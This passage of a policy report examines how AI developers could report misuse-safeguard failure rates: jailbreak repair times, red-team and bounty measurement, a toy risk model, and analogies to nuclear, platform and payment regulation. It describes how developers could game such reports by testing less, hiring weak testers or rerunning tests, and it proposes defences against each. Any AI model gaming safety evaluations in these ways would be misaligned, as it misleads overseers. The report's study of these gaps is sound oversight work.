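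A test on one day doesn't measure how quickly a firm repairs its safeguards. Within 18 days of the government's order, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also raised more false alarms in routine coding. Other firms may take much longer. Suppose that users discover four equally serious jailbreaks a year at each of two firms, one after another, so that both firms report four failures. If the first firm repairs each jailbreak in three days and the second takes 45, a working jailbreak is available on 12 days of the year at the first firm and 180 at the second.

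A developer that releases its model's weights may also run a hosted version behind classifiers and report a low failure rate for the hosted version. That rate would be accurate for the hosted version, but an attacker would probably use a downloaded copy, which the developer can't repair. The developer therefore needs to report a separate rate for each.

### Two firms with different mixes of attempts

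Even if two firms had the same rules, equally strong models and the same kinds of customer, ranking them by their overall rates could still put them in the wrong order. The following example uses two invented firms.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, biological attempts | 1% | 0.5% |
| Failure rate, cyber attempts | 10% | 8% |
| Share of attempts that are biological | 90% | 20% |
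| Overall failure rate | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Rate on an equal mix | 5.5% | 4.25% |

Firm B has a lower failure rate than Firm A in both subjects, but its overall rate is more than three times as high because 80% of its attempts are in cyber security, where both firms fail more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Firms can also easily lower their overall rate by changing their mix of attempts. If A added biological attempts until they made up 95% of its total, its overall rate would fall to 1.45% with no change to its safeguards.

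The remedy is standardisation, which demographers use to compare death rates in countries with young and old populations. A regulator chooses one mix of subjects and applies it to every firm:

standardised rate = sum over all subjects of (share of the subject in the common mix × the firm's failure rate in that subject)

With half the weight on each subject, A's rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%, and B's is 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 8% = 4.25%.

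Since B is better in both subjects, it has the lower failure rate under any common mix. The choice of mix matters when each firm is better in a different subject. Suppose a firm C fails on 2% of biological attempts and 5% of cyber attempts. On an equal mix, C's rate is 3.5% and A's is 5.5%. On a mix that is 90% biological, C's is 2.3% and A's is 1.9%. A has the lower rate whenever biological attempts make up more than five sixths of the mix. Whoever sets the mix therefore partly decides which firm looks safer, and should set it before seeing the results.

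Standardisation also magnifies chance errors. If A made 1,000 attempts, only 100 were in cyber security, but the equal mix gives those 100 half the weight. The margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points on A's overall rate of 1.9%, but about three points on its standardised rate of 5.5%, so B's lead of 1.25 points could easily be luck. Each firm would need roughly 1,100 attempts in each subject just to bring the lead's margin of error down to 1.25 points. A regulator that intends to standardise should therefore require a minimum number of attempts in every subject.

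### Which differences a regulator can correct

The same formula works for any feature that firms record for each attempt, such as the access route, the language or the category of cyber use. A regulator can also correct for judge error if it knows each judge's error rates.

Reweighting can't make firms' rates comparable when they put different requests under the same heading. If A counts a blocked network scan as a cyber attempt and B counts only malware, their cyber rates still measure different things after reweighting. More data won't help either. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a drug trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another, which would be misleading however many patients took part.

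Because firms differ in their policies and safety margins, they need to face a common test, with the same requests and the same definition of failure. Artificial Analysis limits its Safety Index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, which avoids many disputes about policy and makes the comparison fairer. But much of cyber security is dual use, and there a regulator would have to decide for itself which answers count as failures. A common test must also specify the type of account and the access route, or it will compare one firm's public service with another's trusted tier.

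Comparing firms takes judgement even when they all take the same test. No formula can establish how many failures on a weak model equal one on a strong model, or how many cyber failures equal one biological failure. Officials also have to judge whether a firm vets its trusted users properly. They could publish the weights they choose and show whether other reasonable weights would change the ranking. If the ranking would change, they shouldn't publish one.

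### Comparing a firm with its own past

A regulator could avoid much of this problem by comparing each firm only with its own earlier results. Rules, customers and access routes usually vary less within a firm from one quarter to the next than they do between firms. No firm would have to adopt a rival's definition of harm, and inspectors could still use a sudden rise to decide where to look.

A single firm's failure rates can also stop being comparable over time if the firm changes what its safeguards should block. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions. In August it narrowed the classifier, and about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model in its tests. A failure rate for "biology requests that the safeguards should block" would have covered very different requests before and after that change. In September, Anthropic also changed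 its cyber rules to let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws. Gray Swan's automated attacker got the model to identify flaws in code files, which the new policy permits. Some of the same answers might have counted as failures under the June rules.

Firms can repair such breaks by running the old and new models on the same test. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks from its automated attack test, added seven and upgraded the model that checks for cheating. It then reran the test on Fable 5 and two other earlier models, so the results for all four came from the same version of the test. This works only while the firm can still run the old model with its old safeguards.

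A more serious objection is that a trend measures improvement, not safety. A firm whose failure rate falls from 40% to 30% has a better trend than one whose rate stays at 1%. A flat trend can also be bad news if the model has become much more capable in the meantime.

Attackers can choose between firms, and Oathout and colleagues argue that when a well-protected model refuses, an attacker will turn to a more permissive one. A regulator therefore needs to know which sufficiently capable model is easiest to misuse, and it can't learn that from any one firm's history. Scale's cyber test and the expert tests described earlier found gaps between models that were large enough to be meaningful even if the measurements were fairly imprecise. But a small change in the mix or the policy, or chance variation in the test results, could reverse a gap like the one between firms A and B.

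Developers' own figures are therefore more useful for tracking each firm over time than for comparing firms. Comparisons should rely on a test that one outside body runs on every firm, and should place firms in broad bands instead of ranking them by differences of a percentage point or two.

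## Failure rates that other regulators already collect

Firms in other industries already report failure rates on a fixed schedule. American nuclear plants have sent safety indicators to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) every quarter since 2000. The NRC also tests the plants with mock attacks that closely resemble red teaming. In the EU, online platforms must publish error rates for their automated moderation, and payment firms must check more customers if their fraud rate rises too high.

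### Unplanned reactor shutdowns

Nuclear engineers call a sudden shutdown of a reactor a scram. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the formula for the main indicator:

scram rate = unplanned scrams in the past four quarters × 7,000 / hours of operation in those quarters

The count includes both automatic and manual scrams. The 7,000 hours represent a year of operation at 80% of capacity. The NRC sorts the results into four colour bands.

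| Band | Unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 or fewer | Routine inspections, and the plant corrects its own problems |
| White | More than 3, up to 6 | The NRC may increase its oversight |
| Yellow | More than 6, up to 25 | The NRC must take specific action |
| Red | More than 25 | The NRC considers the loss of safety margin unacceptable |

A plant's colour band can depend on how many hours its reactor ran. Three unplanned scrams exceed the limit only if the reactor has run for less than 7,000 hours. The Callaway plant in Missouri had three in 2020, which would have left it in the green band in a normal year. But it had run for fewer hours than usual, so the NRC increased its oversight, GlobalSpec reported.

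The NRC set the limit for green so that about 95% of plants had stayed within it in the past. It used models of how reactor accidents develop to decide where yellow and red start. Yellow starts at the scram rate that would raise the yearly chance of core damage by one in 100,000, and red at the rate that would raise it by one in 10,000. The yellow and red limits therefore correspond roughly to levels of harm. No similarly mature model converts a jailbreak success rate into the chance of a biological attack.

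Chance has a small effect on the colours. American plants reported 92 scrams in 2000, or about 0.9 per reactor. If scrams happened at random at that rate, a reactor would have about a 1.3% probability of four or more in a year, so one or two of the roughly 100 reactors would turn white each year by chance alone.

Plant operators calculate their own figures, and NRC inspectors check them. The NRC can also compare the figures with the separate reports that operators file on individual events. A scram is hard to hide because the plant stops producing electricity and the NRC keeps inspectors at every site, whereas a harmful answer from a chatbot leaves no such sign.

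Even so, the indicator caused a dispute almost immediately. Some people in the industry worried that operators would hesitate to shut down a reactor by hand if doing so counted against the plant. NRC (2002) describes a six-month trial of a replacement indicator. Staff applied the new definition to the 92 scrams from 2000 and found that it would probably have missed 13. It also would not have removed the incentive to delay a shutdown, so the NRC kept the original. Similarly, if an AI developer's indicator counted jailbreaks found by its own staff, the developer would have an incentive to lower the count by searching less.

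Definitions still cause trouble, even for scrams, which are much more clear-cut events than harmful answers. The NRC separately counts scrams that require extra work from operators, and the industry now wants to abolish this count. Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, notes that plants had submitted eight questions about indicators since 2022, and that four of them concerned this count.

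### Drills that plants can repeat

Another NRC indicator works more like a safeguard test. Plants hold emergency drills and report how often staff correctly classify the emergency, notify the authorities and recommend ways to protect the public. A success rate of at least 90% over two years is rated green. To set that limit, the NRC used 1,410 tasks from past exercises, of which staff had failed 51. It had to infer the successes by assuming that inspectors would have recorded any significant failure. Any failure the inspectors missed therefore counted as a success, just as a harmful answer that nobody detected would in a developer's logs.

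Plants may hold as many drills as they like. A plant with 52 successes in 60 tasks (87%) could return to green by adding 40 tasks without a mistake, which would raise its rate to 92%. NRC staff considered a cap but decided that extra drills were welcome because they make people better at responding to an emergency. Extra test prompts don't improve an AI model's safeguards, so a developer that added easy ones would improve only its reported rate.

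The NRC did close another loophole. A plant could have sent the same well-rehearsed team to every drill, so the NRC added an indicator for the share of key emergency staff who take part in drills. At least 80% must take part for the plant to get a green rating on this indicator.

### How often indicators leave the green band

Nuclear plants' indicators are almost always green. Government auditors found in 2006 that the indicators were green more than 99% of the time, according to *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2011) by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the NRC's oversight.

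The NRC combines the indicators with its own inspection findings, which it grades with the same colours, and places each reactor in one of five categories. A reactor in the best category gets only routine inspections, and the NRC shuts down any in the worst. In an average quarter between 2000 and 2010, 80 reactors were in the best category and 23 were in the others.

UCS concludes that inspection findings decided nearly all of these placements. The 99% figure isn't enough to show this, because about 100 reactors with nearly 20 indicators each produce some 2,000 readings a quarter. The other 1% could be about 20 readings, almost enough to account for the 23 reactors. But UCS also examined the readings for 16 reactors in one quarter of 2010 and found virtually all of them green.

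Warnings did lead to improvements at Palo Verde, a plant in Arizona. Its owner at first dismissed poor indicators and inspection findings as isolated events. The NRC sent more inspectors, who found more problems, and the owner eventually replaced the plant's senior managers.

Before introducing the indicators, the NRC tried them on 17 reactors whose performance it had already judged. The indicators generally separated poor performers from superior ones but were less effective with average ones. The NRC had judged one of the 17, Davis-Besse in Ohio, to be average.

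### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles and corroded the steel. Less than half an inch of metal remained, according to a statement at a U.S. House hearing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that no American reactor had come closer to a meltdown since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

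A month later, the NRC held a public meeting on the plant's results for the previous year, which put it among the best performers in the country. A reactor gets into the best category only if all its indicators and inspection findings are within the expected range, so Davis-Besse's indicators must have been green. One of them measured coolant leakage, but its limits came from the plant's operating rules, and a leak can apparently stay within those limits while it destroys the lid. The scram rate didn't reveal the corrosion either, because a reactor with a corroding lid can run for months without a shutdown.

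The good rating also made the problem harder to find. UCS quotes the NRC's own review, which found that Davis-Besse had received little inspection because the regional office considered it a good performer and prioritized other plants. Inspector posts stayed vacant for long periods. The few inspections produced few findings, which seemed to confirm that the plant was doing well. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it stopped inspecting developers that reported low failure rates.

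The NRC also depended heavily on the plant's owner for information. In August 2001, after inspections at another plant revealed large cracks in similar nozzles, the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, proposed to wait until April 2002. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then compromised on mid-February after estimating that the risk of an accident in the meantime was fairly low. GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* criticised the NRC, which replied that it must rely on plants to provide complete and accurate information. GAO answered that the NRC should not rely too much on information from plants.

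The NRC accepts in its current guidance that some serious events may happen with little or no warning from the indicators, which is one reason it uses the indicators alongside inspections. However, the agency is now cutting inspections too. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* puts the reduction in direct inspection effort at 38% for the main programme, with most of the changes taking effect in July 2026.

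### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

US law requires the NRC to test each nuclear plant's defences with a mock attack at least once every three years. Under the procedure used through 2025, inspectors spent a week studying the plant's defences. They then took advice from US special forces and designed attacks aimed at possible weaknesses. About two weeks later, a mock adversary force carried out the attacks, using laser equipment and blanks in place of live ammunition.

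The attackers try to reach a "target set", a minimum combination of equipment whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or spent fuel. The NRC rates an exercise ineffective if the attackers simulate destroying the whole set, and marginal if they simulate destroying only part of it. The rating is indeterminate if something artificial about the exercise distorts the result too much. AI testers could use a similar category for attempts that a software error spoiled.

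The test is not fully independent. Nuclear companies and their trade association manage the two teams of attackers under NRC supervision. A plant also knows when the attack is coming and can object to a scenario it considers unrealistic, according to an NRC background paper.

In 2025 the NRC completed 33 exercises in 18 inspections, one of them at a nuclear fuel facility. It rated 30 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective. The failure rate was 6% per exercise, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 20% if the exercises were independent. If the two failures happened at different sites, the rate per site was 11%. The NRC recorded only eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, and never more than two in a year, so a doubling from one year to the next would be very weak evidence of a real change.

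Congress receives a public report with these totals and a confidential one with details of each exercise. The public version doesn't reveal which plants failed, since that could help a real attacker. Outsiders can therefore follow the national failure rate, but people who live near a plant can't find out how its guards performed.

All eight ineffective exercises led to green findings, the least serious kind. The plant has to correct the weaknesses, but a green finding doesn't move it out of the best category. An indicator can define failure clearly and still have almost no effect on a firm's rating.

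Earlier results were much worse. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that 27 of those tested (47%) had failed to stop the attackers, even though the plants had strengthened their security in advance. Lyman, who works for UCS, writes that the industry was embarrassed and pressured the NRC to end the programme. The NRC did so that summer, then restored it after staff took their objections to the press.

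Lyman accepts that security has improved greatly since then, and estimates that 5% to 10% of plants now fail each year. The 47% was a rate per plant, so it isn't directly comparable with the 6% per exercise in 2025. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC also increased the size of the force that plants must be able to resist.

The failure rate may soon disappear from the public report. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026), the NRC's top staff official, proposed that the agency stop calling exercises effective or ineffective. Losing an exercise would also no longer count as a violation in itself. King argued that simulations and pauses can distort the results, and that the labels had encouraged plants to treat exercises as contests and to dispute the scenarios. King acknowledged that people might see the change as making plants less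 accountable.

The commissioners approved the new approach in April 2026 and gave plants a larger role in designing the scenarios. They also went further than the staff had proposed by deciding that, after the current three-year cycle, the NRC will watch one exercise that the plant runs itself (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Lyman considers this legally doubtful and argues that it gives plants too many chances to arrange a result in their favour.

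King's complaint about distorted results is fair. But according to the NRC's background paper, the exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't see in a plant's documents, although fewer than they used to. If plants write the scenarios, run the attack and receive no rating, Congress and the public won't be able to tell from the totals whether security is getting worse.

### Error rates on online platforms

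The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms report every six months, with figures for each official EU language, and undergo a yearly independent audit. The act sets no maximum error rate and doesn't define what counts as an error.

In their early reports, several platforms gave the share of automated removals that they had reversed after an appeal. A platform that removes a million posts, receives 50,000 appeals and reverses 20,000 of the removals can report an error rate of 2%. Like Anthropic's figures on ban appeals, this rate leaves out errors that users didn't appeal and doesn't measure the miss rate. The European Commission has since introduced a common reporting template, which applies to data from July 2025 onward.

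YouTube voluntarily publishes a figure that does include misses. Its "violative view rate" is the estimated share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. Reviewers check a sample of viewed videos, whether or not YouTube's software has flagged them. For the last quarter of 2020, the estimate was 0.16% to 0.18% of views.

Sampling works for YouTube because the failures are fairly common. The classifier in the earlier invented example missed five harmful exchanges in 100 million, a rate about 34,000 times lower than YouTube's. YouTube's rate also depends on its rules. When it bans a new kind of video, the rate can rise until its software can detect it, even though what viewers see hasn't changed. A view of a spam video also counts as much as a view of a terrorist one.

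### Fraud thresholds for payment firms

EU rules normally require strong customer authentication for online payments, such as a password combined with a code sent to a phone. A payment firm may skip this for payments it judges to be low-risk, provided that its fraud rate is low enough. It calculates the rate each quarter:

fraud rate = value of fraudulent remote payments / value of all remote payments of the same type

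The maximum rate depends on the size of the payments that the firm wants to exempt.

| Exempt payments up to | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A firm with €500,000 of fraud in €1 billion of card payments has a fraud rate of 0.05%. This is within the 0.06% limit, so the firm may exempt low-risk payments of up to €250. If fraud rises to €700,000, the rate is 0.07% and the firm must tell its regulator. After two quarters in a row above the limit, the firm can exempt only payments of up to €100 until its rate has been back within the limit for a quarter. An auditor checks the method and the reported rates every year, and an auditor from outside the firm must do this at least once every three years.

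Of these examples, this one has the strongest link between a reported rate and a consequence. The rules already specify what happens at 0.07%, so nobody has to decide whether that rate is worrying. Firms also have a commercial reason to keep fraud down, since extra authentication steps can put customers off a purchase.

Payment fraudsters adapt to safeguards, as people who misuse AI do. Stronger authentication has led criminals to trick people into making payments themselves, which authentication does little to prevent. But a fraud rate is much easier to measure than a safeguard miss rate, because fraud victims usually notice missing money and complain to their bank, while a user who gets harmful help from an AI model wanted that help and has no reason to report it.

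The denominator is also easier to measure, because a euro is worth the same at every firm and firms already record every payment. But the rate covers fully authenticated payments as well as exempt ones, so a firm can offset fraud on exempt payments with safer, authenticated ones.

### Accidents and attacks

Counting scrams doesn't itself make a reactor's pumps more or less likely to fail, although the people who run the plant may respond to the count. Past scram rates are therefore a reasonable guide to future ones as long as the plant stays much the same. By contrast, an attacker who learns which requests an AI developer tests can switch to others, and a jailbreak posted online can raise the failure rate overnight. The NRC publishes scram rates for each reactor but keeps the details of security weaknesses secret because attackers could use them.

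Hours of operation are also a natural measure of exposure to accidents. Every plant counts them the same way and can't easily add thousands of safe hours to improve its rate. AI testers, however, can add thousands of prompts in an afternoon, and an hour of a specialist's work is very different from an hour of a novice's.

The NRC handles this problem in its mock attacks by specifying the attacker. All power reactors must be able to resist the same "design basis threat", which describes the attackers' characteristics, equipment and tactics. An AI regulator could similarly specify an attacker's skill, tools and time, and have testers act as that attacker against every developer's model.

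Such a definition needs regular updating, and the firms it applies to have a reason to keep the threat it describes easy to defend against. The NRC plans to limit how many features of the threat a single exercise can combine, using a scoring method that the industry is developing. King expects this to make scenarios more realistic, but admits that the exercises could appear to no longer test the full threat. A definition for AI would go out of date much faster, as a fixed list of jailbreaks does, because attackers' tools can improve within months.

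## What a regular safeguard report could contain

AI developers don't yet regularly report a safeguard failure rate to any regulator, but researchers have worked out much of what such a report would need. Some have proposed what to count and who should count it, and others have tried to estimate danger from test results.

### Proposals for what to report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the independent clearinghouse to publish the figures. It would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them with one scoring guide, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. It would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws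 to the center, though developers can choose not to take part.

A clearinghouse would do the grading instead of developers. But its counts would still depend on how many people were looking for jailbreaks, so a regulator would also need results from tests where the amount of effort spent looking is known.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, the basis of its leaderboard, is a test of this kind. To pass, a model must not reliably give usable help with weapons or cyber attacks in response to any known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks. According to Timm and colleagues, a model that fails lacks defences that other developers already use, but one that passes may still be insecure, because the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences improve, so passes from different years may not be comparable.

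The research institute GovAI has come closest to designing a reporting form. In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, it recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on harmless prompts. They would also report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs after a bypass. Developers would report separate results for each major version of the product.

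STREAM is an existing checklist for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities. It does not cover safeguards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' model reports from spring 2025 with the checklist.

### From testers' hours to a risk estimate

None of these figures measures how much danger remains. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* gives a five-step plan for assessing safeguards, with a template for developers. The developer states which attackers and harms the safeguards must stop, describes the safeguards, tests them before and after release, and argues that the evidence is good enough.

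*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through these steps for an imaginary developer. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Each red teamer then tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many answers they have obtained after each hour of work. Because bans would interrupt the search, the developer only tells red teamers when it would have banned them, and adds the time needed to get a new account to their recorded time. A second red team measures how long getting a new account takes.

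The next step converts this extra time into risk. Let a be the number of people who attempt an attack each year, D the average damage of a successful attack, and p(t) the chance of success after t days of work. Attackers differ in how long they will persist, and f(t) describes how that time is distributed. Then

expected damage per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The model treats safeguards as a delay. An attacker who needs r answers and uses Q a day would finish in r/Q days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another E(r) days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success that much later:

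p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

In an invented example, ten people a year try to make a weapon with a model's help. Each needs 60 answers, uses two a day, and has a 10% chance of success after using all of them. Without safeguards this takes 30 days, and half of them would persist that long, so the expected number of successes is 0.5 a year (10 × 0.5 × 0.1). If the safeguards add 90 days and only 5% would persist for 120, the expected number falls to 0.05 a year. The developer then subtracts the successes it would expect if the model didn't exist, say 0.02, which leaves 0.03 a year as the model's contribution. A universal jailbreak posted online could cut the 90 days to one or two and raise the expected number of successes back to nearly 0.5 a year.

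Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden appearance of such a jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. A developer that promised to respond within a month would therefore have acted in time.

The calculation's weak point is that little is known about its inputs. If 15% of attackers in the example would persist for 120 days instead of 5%, the AI model's contribution rises from 0.03 to 0.13 successes a year, and no red team can measure attackers' persistence. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model. It assumes that an attack takes at least two weeks of work, and they leave faster threats, which could include some cyber attacks, as an open question. The calculation is useful for deciding how many hours of resistance to demand, but a regulator should still ask for the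 hours themselves.

### A quarterly report from an invented developer

Suppose a developer called Larkfield reports on the biological safeguards of its main model. Its users had 600 million exchanges with the model during the quarter. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists who found a universal jailbreak | 2 | 6 specialists with up to 50 hours each | 33% | 4% to 78% |
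| Common private test, one attempt per goal | 12 goals | 1,000 goals | 1.2% | 0.7% to 2.1% |
| Common private test, up to ten attempts per goal | 41 goals | 1,000 goals | 4.1% | 3.0% to 5.5% |
| Confirmed jailbreaks at severity level 2 or above | 6 | 2,000 hours of bounty testing | 3 per 1,000 hours | 1.1 to 6.5 per 1,000 hours |
| Median time to fix them | – | The same 6 jailbreaks | 7 days | 2 to more than 40 days |
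| Estimated misses in traffic | About 77 | About 1,277 harmful exchanges | 6% | 16 to 250 misses |
| False positives in traffic | About 299,000 | About 600 million harmless exchanges | 0.05% | Under 0.001 points either way |

The first measure uses a fixed budget, so Larkfield can't stop the test early when it is going well. The two successful specialists needed 31 and 44 hours. Counting the specialists who succeed avoids the doubtful assumption that a break is equally likely in every hour. The interval is very wide because only six specialists took part. Even with eight successes among 24 specialists, it would run from about 16% to 55%. The measure can therefore detect a collapse in the safeguards, such as all six specialists succeeding within an hour, but not a modest decline.

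An outside body runs the private test on every developer's model with the same goals, attacks and judge. Because the judge flags so few answers, experts can read them all and discard the false alarms before the count goes into the table. The judge's misses are harder to correct. If it missed a quarter of the goals on which the safeguards failed, the true number of failures would be about 55, not 41.

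Larkfield also lists its 23 less severe jailbreaks by level. All six serious ones came from its bounty, so dividing them by the hours worked there gives a fair rate. Jailbreaks from other sources, such as a researcher's email or a forum post, would need to be listed separately, without a rate, because nobody knows how many hours of searching produced them.

Larkfield fixed five of the six serious jailbreaks after 2, 4, 5, 9 and 21 days, and the sixth is still open after 40. The median time to fix is therefore 7 days. Leaving out the open case would lower the median to 5 days, and Larkfield could then lower it further by never fixing the hardest jailbreaks. The report should therefore list the age of every open case. An outsider should also retry each jailbreak and some close variants before Larkfield counts it as fixed, since a developer can block one exact prompt without fixing the underlying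 weakness.

The estimated number of misses comes from two samples. Larkfield blocked 300,000 exchanges, and reviewers who read 1,000 of them found four that were truly harmful, which suggests about 1,200 in all. Larkfield also planted 1,000 harmful requests in its traffic, and 60 got harmful answers. If real harmful requests got through at the same rate, about 77 did (1,200 × 0.06 / 0.94). Most of the uncertainty comes from the first sample, because reviewers found only four harmful exchanges.

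Larkfield would need a second table for cyber security and, as GovAI recommends, separate results for each major way of accessing the model. A cover page would give the model version, the kind of account the testers used, the share of traffic exempt from the classifiers and any change in what the safeguards are meant to block.

### Fixed limits

A regulator could set the same limit for every developer, such as requiring that safeguards fail on no more than 5% of the private test's goals within ten attempts. Larkfield's 4.1% is under this limit, but its interval reaches 5.5%. If the regulator requires the whole interval to be under 5%, Larkfield fails. Larkfield could then pay the outside tester to run more goals. With 4,000 goals and the same failure rate, the interval would shrink to about 3.5% to 4.8%, and Larkfield would pass. Under this rule, uncertainty counts against the developer,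 which is sensible when the developer decides whether to release the model.

Choosing the limit is harder. FAR.AI colour-codes its estimates of what it costs to break a model's safeguards, marking them weak below $500 and strong above $5,000. Those are convenient round numbers, whereas the upper limits for reactor shutdowns came from models of accidents. Clymer and colleagues' method could supply a limit based on harm, but that limit would be only as good as the guesses used to calculate it.

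One limit also won't suit every model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, pairs a key risk indicator, which measures a source of danger (usually what the model can do), with a key control indicator, which measures the protection against it. When the risk indicator crosses a threshold, the control indicator must meet a matching target. Larkfield's limit might be 5% while its model gives novices only slight help with biology, and 1% once tests show substantial help. The framework also recommends watching for danger outside the company, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime. GovAI similarly wants the requirements to state how safeguards must strengthen as a model becomes more useful for biological misuse.

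Some developers' safety policies are far from this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for defining its risk thresholds in numbers. The developer scored 10% for matching those thresholds with containment measures, because it promised to restrict systems to authorised users but didn't explain who those users were.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

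Anthropic recently made the kind of decision that such pairs should trigger. Its chief executive disclosed on November 30 that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to the passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

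The pause is separate from Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. That delay is mainly meant to give the company time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The decision uses the same logic as a paired indicator, since more capable models need better classifiers. But the quoted passage doesn't include a measure. The standard could be a miss rate, the number of hours specialists must try without succeeding, or the judgement of senior staff. Without knowing which, outsiders can't tell how far short the classifiers fell, when the pause should end, or whether another company's released models would meet the same standard. Anthropic probably has internal figures, and publishing even one of them with its target would answer most of these questions.

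Amodei wants a similar rule to become law. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay calls for blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Enforcing such a law would require deciding whether safeguards had improved enough, and a report like Larkfield's could supply much of the evidence.

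### Changes and missing figures

A regulator that can't justify a fixed limit could instead act when a developer's results get worse. Suppose Larkfield's safeguards failed on 22 of the 1,000 goals last quarter and 41 this quarter. If nothing had changed, a difference that large would appear less than 2% of the time, so inspectors would have good reason to ask what happened.

The more figures a developer reports, however, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If a developer reports 20 figures each quarter and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm that quarter is about 64% when the errors are independent (1 − 0.95^20). Acting only when the same figure triggers an alarm two quarters in a row would reduce this to about 5%, but would add three months' delay. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, that was long enough for a universal jailbreak to push the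 risk over the limit. Developers therefore need to report severe jailbreaks immediately, whatever the quarterly figures are.

A gradual decline in safeguards can also go unnoticed. If the failure rate starts at 2% and rises by half a percentage point each quarter, it reaches 6% after two years, but each quarter's rise is hard to distinguish from chance in a test of 1,000 goals. Comparing each quarter with a fixed starting year, as well as with the previous quarter, would show the increase.

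Missing figures should also trigger questions, because otherwise a developer with bad results could avoid them by leaving a line blank. A developer without a bounty should have to write "not tested" rather than zero. Developers may also leave gaps for legal reasons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe legal scholars' warnings that a written record of a model's risks could later help people who sue the developer for negligence, so a company may prefer not to create one. A legislature could reduce this incentive by limiting the use of reported figures in lawsuits, but that would also make it harder for victims to prove their case.

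A blank line, like most of these triggers, doesn't show that the safeguards are weak, so the first response should be an inspection or an outside test at the developer's expense. Restricting a model because of one quarterly figure would be hard to defend when the interval around that figure is as wide as most of Larkfield's.

### Less testing and weaker testers

Developers could lower their counts by looking less hard. Reporting the upper end of each interval removes much of the benefit, because less testing widens the interval. A developer that finds no serious jailbreaks in 100 hours of bounty testing can rule out only rates above about 30 per thousand hours, by the 3/T rule from expert testing. Larkfield found six in 2,000 hours, but its upper limit is lower, at 6.5 per thousand hours.

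Repeating a test and reporting only the best result is harder to spot. If each specialist has a one-in-three chance of breaking the safeguards, all six will fail to break them in about 9% of tests. A developer that secretly ran the test four times would have about a 31% chance of getting at least one test in which nobody broke the safeguards. To prevent this, testers could register each test with the regulator before it starts, and the developer would have to report every registered test. Staff from outside organizations who work inside the company could watch for unregistered tests. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's.

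Developers could also make their safeguards look stronger by hiring weak testers. Clymer and colleagues propose choosing red teamers with proven skill in evading safeguards, paying them large sums for success, and excluding anyone with shares in the company. They would also give testers at least as much information as a novice attacker could get. A regulator could check the team's skill by having it attack an older model that other specialists have already broken. If the team fails, its failure to break the new model is only weak evidence that the new safeguards work.

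Developers can also set severity grades too low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting an independent expert hear appeals from researchers who think a developer graded their jailbreak too low. If the developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign the decision and the published statistics would include it, so frequent overruling would at least be public.

### Tuning to the test, and blocking too much

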